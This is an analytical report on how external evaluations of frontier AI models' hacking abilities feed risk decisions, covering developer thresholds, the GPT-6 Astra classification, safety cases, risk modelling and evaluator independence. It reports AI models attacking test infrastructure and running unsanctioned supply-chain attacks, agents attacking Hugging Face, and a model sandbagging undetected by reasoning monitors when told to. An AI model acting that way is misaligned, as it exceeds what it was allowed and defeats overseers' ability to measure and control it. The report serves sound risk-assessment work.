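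Attackers often have cheaper methods than the most impressive ones in a test. A criminal who can buy a working password for the pump maker's network has little reason to pay for an agent to look for a zero-day in its file-transfer server. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues". The small number of confirmed AI-developed zero-day attacks may mean that attackers rarely need zero-days, so it is poor evidence that models can't find them. Attackers could need them more often if companies start fixing known flaws faster.

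Safeguards and restricted access keep some attackers away from the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026, and every cyber case in its report involved less capable models. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. This is good evidence that the restrictions stopped that group. The lack of known misuse of Fable and Mythos is weaker evidence that the restrictions work, because Anthropic may have missed some cases. The recorded attacks also mostly involved weaker models than the latest tests did, so they can't confirm or refute the results on Zero Energy.

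Price is a smaller obstacle. IT-Administrator reports that underground sellers charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens for access to models. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, which would cost between about $7 and $1,830 at those prices. AISI reported a cost of $168. Stolen access isn't necessarily cheaper than official access, but it hides the buyer's identity. The comparison assumes that the seller can supply an equally capable model without its safeguards, which may not be true.

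Other attackers take over a company's cloud account instead of using the market. Help Net Security reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some of these cases, and reached $1 million in the worst. These attackers don't pay the bill, so a large token budget is no obstacle until the victim notices. A test that stops at a low budget because a typical criminal couldn't afford more would underestimate what they can do.

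Attackers still need skill, but public frameworks reduce how much. GTG-1002's operators built their own system in 2025, whereas later groups could download PentAGI or ARTEX. CyberInsider describes a criminal who used a group of agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. Attackers also still make mistakes that models don't prevent. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed his own server's address and the access tokens for several automated messaging accounts.

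Motive also limits use, so a framework with the same test result may be used early by one group and not at all by another. A spy who wants to stay in the pump maker's network for a year may avoid a fast, noisy framework, even if it would probably get in. An extortion gang may not mind being noticed after it has copied the data.

#### The delay before open models catch up

Developers' access controls don't apply to open-weight models that attackers run on their own computers. AISI estimates that these models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and its range results roughly match that estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens. Kimi K3, released about five months later in July with plans to publish its weights, averaged 17. The delay was only about three months when measured by the first complete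 run of the range, from Mythos Preview in April to Kimi K3 in July, but this figure is less reliable because it depends on a single success.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the estimate holds, an open-weight model could match it between about March and June 2027. The delay could grow if the largest models become too expensive for other developers to imitate, or shrink if these developers learn to train on the closed models' answers. An open-weight model with the same score may not cost the same to use, and a criminal would need enough computers to run it.

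For attacks on known flaws, however, an open model several months behind frontier models may already be good enough. The NCSC says the AI used in recent attacks came from "cheap, capable open models" and illegal resellers, and exploit_agent could use both frontier models and models running locally.

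## Using the results in a risk decision

A developer uses this evidence to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release, and a company like the insulin-pump maker uses it to decide how quickly it must repair its servers. Developers have tried to settle part of their decision in advance by publishing capability thresholds.

### The developers' thresholds

The table shortens the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected from its members in February 2026. Companies revise these texts, so a decision should name the version in force when it is made. OpenAI still used almost the same definition of Critical in September.

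| Developer | Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up, by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice |
| OpenAI | Critical | Either find and exploit zero-days of every severity, with no human help, in "many hardened real world critical systems", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal |
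| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | Cyber operations | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for instance by finding new chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Take over, from start to finish and automatically, a company-sized network that follows best security practice |

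OpenAI defines its Critical level without reference to an attacker, so a test without human participants can show that a model has reached it. Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, which no capability test can establish on its own because harm also depends on how many people attack and whom they target.

Meta's threshold comes close to describing the Zero Energy range. If a Meta model took over that range, Meta would have good reason to treat the threshold as crossed, though it could object that the network was small and lacked recent updates. Google would still have to estimate how much more damage attackers could do with the same ability.

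The Forum compares capability thresholds with three alternatives. A limit on the computing used in training is the easiest to measure, but more computing doesn't always mean more danger. A limit on the likelihood or severity of harm addresses risk directly, but nobody can yet estimate either reliably. An outcome threshold, such as Meta's, is based on a specific damaging event, but realistic events are hard to define and test. Most members have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

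Most of the members' thresholds concern either help for people with little expertise or attacks that a model carries out alone. The Forum notes that skilled, well-funded groups get less attention, although they may be able to do the most harm. The GTG-1002 campaign, in which a capable team used a model to work faster, fits neither type of threshold well. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception because it also covers experts who use the model to attack hardened targets in new ways. The Forum also leaves open how to count a small gain spread over thousands of novices, the danger that the dental practices face in the earlier example.

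Developers have not agreed on what "significant" help or "state of the art" security means, and the Forum recommends that they try to agree. Until they do, the developer and the evaluator should write down working definitions before the first run. For example, they might define "hardened" as the newest release with all the protections its maker recommends turned on, and "many" as at least five of ten products that the evaluator chooses.

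### How OpenAI came to treat GPT-6 Astra as Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to let government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI cited the preliminary finding and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training.

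On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. All the cyber results it published that day came from its own tests. OpenAI published Irregular's results two days later in its system card, a document about a model's abilities and safeguards. The table compares the main evidence with the two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough to meet the threshold.

| Evidence | Published | Run by | Result for GPT-6 Astra | Condition it bears on |
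|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 1 September | OpenAI | 100% | Neither directly, because the flaws were public |
| 20 recent flaws in V8 | 1 September | OpenAI | Two zero-days found and used | Zero-day exploits |
| Hardened browser and operating system | 1 September | OpenAI | A working attack on each | Zero-day exploits |
| Sandbox Bench: 22 software components | 3 September | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | Zero-day exploits, in part |
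| FrontierCyber | 3 September | Irregular | 86 of 226, none on a fully hardened target | Zero-day exploits, for and against |
| CyScenarioBench | 3 September | Irregular | 9 of 10 scenarios solved at least once | Attacks from start to finish, in part |
| Zero Energy | 1 December | AISI | 11 of 11 completed runs | Attacks from start to finish |

OpenAI had retired the internal CTF tasks and CVE-Bench, which it had used to test for the High level, because models had saturated them. ExploitBench had a similar problem. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. The 100% score is therefore weak evidence of an ability to discover new flaws. Sandbox Bench is more useful because all but one of its flaws were zero-days. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited only one of the 22 targets.

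OpenAI didn't state which condition Astra had met. OpenAI's plain-language summary resembles the first condition, but it refers to "many well-protected systems" and leaves out the requirement about all levels of severity. The September evidence supports "several" hardened systems better than "many". OpenAI reported full attacks on two hardened products, and Irregular's zero-days included a browser exploit that worked only with the sandbox off.

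In September there was even less evidence on complete attacks. Zero Energy later tested that condition most directly, but the router error let the model skip the first stage, so even this test didn't cover an attack from start to finish. The result couldn't change OpenAI's classification, but it gave outsiders a reason to accept the classification without relying on OpenAI's own experts.

OpenAI considers two routes to harm: people misusing the model, and the model taking unauthorised action. To test the second, it gave models very hard exploit tasks in environments designed to elicit attacks on the test infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Another external result, which AISI reported on 28 September, was less favourable. In AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others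 rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The tests differ, so neither result refutes the other, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have been too confident. OpenAI had itself warned, in a note added to the system card on 9 September, that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

The Critical label meant that OpenAI had to show its safeguards were strong enough before releasing Astra. The company's leadership decided that they were, on the recommendation of an internal safety group. In one test of those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added filters and monitoring, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. The capability tests determined how strong the safeguards had to be, and separate tests of the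 safeguards supported the decision to release, so a report on hacking ability is not enough on its own to make that decision.

### Arguing from failures

When a model does badly on tests of hacking ability, the developer may want to argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to do this for cyber risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. The developer first describes how attackers could use the model to cause serious harm. It then derives proxy tasks from each description, which stand in for the abilities such an attack would need. Finally, it specifies how to test the model on these tasks and shows that the model fails.

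The argument depends on three assumptions:

- the attacker needs the model for that step and has no other way to complete it;
- the proxy task is no harder than the real step;
- the evaluator tried at least as hard as an attacker would to get a good performance.

For the pump maker's file-transfer server, a suitable proxy task would give the model last year's version of the program and a description of its known flaw. A model that can't exploit that flaw with expert help and a large token budget is very unlikely to find and exploit an unknown flaw in the newest version. Failure on the newest version would be much weaker evidence, because that task is no easier than a real attack.

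Such a case can expire quickly. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's Cooling Tower range in April 2026, but by May AISI had seen a newer version of the same model complete it. A developer who had relied on the April result would have had to withdraw the argument within about a month, even though no new model had come out.

The third assumption is becoming harder to check. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform deliberately, the model could do so without being detected by the monitors of its reasoning. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra did this in the cyber tests without being told to, and its high scores make it unlikely that sandbagging affected those results. But if a later model of this kind scored surprisingly low, a harmless-looking transcript would no longer be enough to rule out sandbagging.

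Inability cases therefore suit models that fail the tests by a wide margin. A small model that can't exploit known flaws even with hints is a good candidate, as long as the developer repeats the tests after each update. GPT-6 Astra is not, because it has already solved most of the tasks that are easier than a real attack. Developers of open-weight models need a wider margin because they can't withdraw a model after someone else retrains it or builds a better scaffold for it.

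### Acting on a success before anyone proves harm

OpenAI's statement of 7 August used a different argument. The company acted because it could no longer defend the claim that Astra was below the threshold. It did not claim that Astra had reached the threshold or would cause damage.

Whether such precaution makes sense depends on the costs of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* the loss that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards and the delay. Acting is worthwhile on average if

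*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards and delay cost $20 million and would prevent $500 million in damage if the model is dangerous. The developer should then act if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 4%. If experts disagree about whether that probability is 20% or 60%, further tests can change the decision only if they could plausibly bring it below 4%. Strong results from a few days of testing can therefore justify a pause, although they would be a poor basis for estimating how often the model succeeds.

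The same calculation can support a faster release if the safeguards themselves cause harm. OpenAI expected Astra's safety checks to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by defenders. The time defenders lose belongs in *C*, so a developer that counts only its own lost sales will underestimate *C*.

Precaution can also become arbitrary if nobody says beforehand what would trigger it. For most of its biology tests, OpenAI publishes an indicative threshold, often the score of a strong human expert, and counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests for High biological ability. OpenAI treated it as High but acknowledged that later laboratory studies might change that view. The published cyber results have no thresholds. Readers can see that Astra solved 10 of 22 Sandbox Bench targets, but they can't tell whether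 5 would also have been enough for Critical. If OpenAI had set a threshold in advance, readers could check whether the company had followed it.

### Putting a number on harm

A quantitative risk model combines the test result with estimates of what the test did not measure. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each model describes one kind of attack, divides it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Human experts and language models translate benchmark scores into these estimates, and a simulation carries the uncertainty through to the final risk estimate.

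The following example uses the same approach with invented figures. Fifty criminal groups each attack four medium-sized manufacturers a year, and a successful attack costs the victim $2 million on average. Success requires the group to get in (20%), then reach the important files (25% of the groups that get in), then finish before anyone stops it (40% of those). The chance of success is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 2%, so the expected damage is

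50 × 4 × 0.02 × $2 million = $8 million a year.

Now a new model does well on a cyber range that starts inside the network and has no defenders. This result is relevant only to the second step. Experts judge that with the model's help, groups that get in would reach the files 55% of the time. The chance of success rises to 4.4%, and the expected damage rises by $9.6 million to $17.6 million.

The experts aren't sure about the 55%, however. If they think the figure could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the increase is between $1.6 million and $14.4 million. A developer with a limit of $10 million in added harm could not say with confidence whether the model exceeds it, even if the cyber range had measured the model's ability perfectly. Most of the doubt comes from converting a cyber range score into a real success rate, so more runs on the same cyber range would barely reduce it.

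The next table shows that assumptions about the other factors matter just as much. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the second step at 55% unless noted.

| Assumption | Damage a year | Increase over $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Only the second step improves | $17.6 million | $9.6 million |
| Cheap attacks also double the number of attempts | $35.2 million | $27.2 million |
| Only 5 of the 50 groups can obtain the model without safeguards | $8.96 million | $0.96 million |
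| Security teams stop more of the AI-assisted attacks, so 15% finish instead of 40% | $6.6 million | A fall of $1.4 million |

In the third row, a developer can release a dangerous model with safeguards and still expect little added harm, as long as the safeguards hold. The last row is possible because a fast, noisy agent could do worse than a patient human when defenders are watching. Tests on a range without defenders can't show whether the first row or the last applies.

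Such a risk model is useful mainly because it exposes assumptions people would otherwise leave unstated. Google DeepMind needs some estimate of this kind to apply its own threshold, which is stated in terms of expected harm. But it is easy to overrate the precision of these estimates. SaferAI based its estimates on scores from Cybench and BountyBench, and the leading AI models have saturated Cybench, so that benchmark would provide the same input for all of them. Anyone using such a risk model today should replace saturated benchmarks and ask the experts for new estimates.

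### Independence and its price

All three arguments are weaker if the developer could have influenced the result, so a reader should check who paid for the test, who chose the tasks, who can see the raw runs and who decides what the public learns.

The Astra case gives partial answers. Irregular used its own suites and published its own article. In its system card, OpenAI reported the firm's scores and its finding that no fully hardened target had been compromised, but left out Irregular's overall judgement that offensive use could pose meaningful risk to real systems. The omission did little harm here, because OpenAI's own conclusion was more alarming. Irregular thanked OpenAI in its article for its commitment to testing, but neither company disclosed in its account who paid for the work or whether OpenAI could have prevented publication.

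There is a good case for tests that developers commission. Building tasks on real phones and databases is expensive, and developers have the money and a reason to spend it. Under a contract, the evaluator can test an unreleased version of the model without safeguards, which an outsider would not get, and can report results before the release instead of months after it. A developer also needs accurate results for its own protection, as OpenAI learned when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

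The main objection is that an evaluator who wants the next contract has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. The client can also influence the result without changing any scores, by giving the evaluator four days instead of four weeks or by excluding a test suite on which the model would do well. Astra doesn't test how serious this problem is, because Irregular's high scores agreed with what OpenAI had already announced. A better test would be a commissioned report that contradicted a client's claim that its model was safe.

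Selective publication can mislead even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer commissions three independent tests and each has a 30% chance of missing a real danger. The chance that at least one looks reassuring is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the developer publishes only that one, the public sees a sound test by a respected firm and draws the wrong conclusion. Developers should therefore list every outside test they commissioned, including those they don't publish.

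An evaluator that serves several developers can also introduce the same error into all their results. Irregular's configuration error affected the tests of four companies, and a blind spot in its tasks would affect them too. Using two firms with separately built test suites costs more, but agreement between their results is stronger evidence than twice as many runs by one firm.

Government institutes depend on developers for access to models, though not for money. AISI again received major US models before their release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In the same article, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, noted that the government's new plans placed no obligation on AI developers. A company could withhold its next model after an unfavourable report.

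Test results can also come out after the model does. AISI finished its runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published the results on 1 December. OpenAI had released the model about two weeks before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The company replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. OpenAI may have known the results when it decided to release the model, but the organisations that might have to defend against its users did not, and they needed the NCSC's advice as early as possible.

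A contract can reduce these problems if it is signed before the first run, sets the fee, guarantees the evaluator's right to publish, and lets the evaluator keep the transcripts. It can also allow a short delay in publication to repair newly found flaws, and let a government institute inspect the raw runs when they can't be published for security reasons.

### How governments use the tests

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 4 August the White House had completed a framework for testing the offensive cyber abilities of advanced American models before their wider release, as an executive order of 2 June had called for. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can decline, and the public can't tell whether an untested model is dangerous or its developer declined for an unrelated reason, such as a lack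 of time. Classified results can guide a government's own decisions, but a private company such as a pump maker won't see them.

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, also assesses foreign models. Its report with AISI on Kimi K3 appeared four days before Moonshot AI's planned deadline for publishing the model's weights. That gave defenders a brief warning before anyone could run the model without supervision. Although CAISI could not stop the release, it could describe the kind of network Kimi K3 could attack, which is more useful to a defender than a score.

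The NCSC used Zero Energy in the same way. It has no power over OpenAI's releases, so it told organisations what to change. Infosecurity Magazine and Help Net Security list the advice, which applies to the pump maker almost line by line:

- Take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, or put them behind a company VPN or identity checks. The file-transfer server might then have been out of reach.
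- Repair vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. The server had gone without updates for a year.
- Protect administrators' accounts and use passkeys where possible. The attackers moved on with credentials that an administrator had left behind.
- Monitor continuously, and prepare to isolate and restore systems. Someone might have noticed the intruders during the four days.
- Replace old systems, or take them offline, if nobody can scan, repair or monitor them.

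Peter Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but said it was newly urgent. The advice is sound however well Zero Energy represents real companies, because every step also helps against human attackers. An organisation that follows it therefore loses little if AISI's result turns out to exaggerate the danger. A company deciding whether to spend millions on rebuilding its network would need better evidence that the result applies to real networks. Monitoring deserves particular attention, because the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

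The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Organisations can use this as a rough deadline for planning, but it is too uncertain to justify waiting until the last month. AISI has cautioned that its earlier measurements of the gap don't predict whether open models will reproduce the latest jumps in ability.

### What a report must state

Before anyone bases a decision on an external evaluation, the report should state:

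- the decision it is meant to inform, the exact threshold and its version, and which results would count as reaching it;
- the model version, the test dates and which safeguards were on;
- where the tasks came from, which attacker they represent and whether they are easier or harder than the real step;
- the model's starting access, the target's defences and whether anyone was watching;
- the scaffold, tools, token budget and number of attempts, with the score at half the budget;
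- the result of every run, including refusals, faults and shortcuts, and how the evaluator counted them;
- who paid, who set the scope, who holds the transcripts, who could block publication and which other tests the developer commissioned;
- which parts of the risk the test did not measure, and what change to the model or its tools would require a new test.
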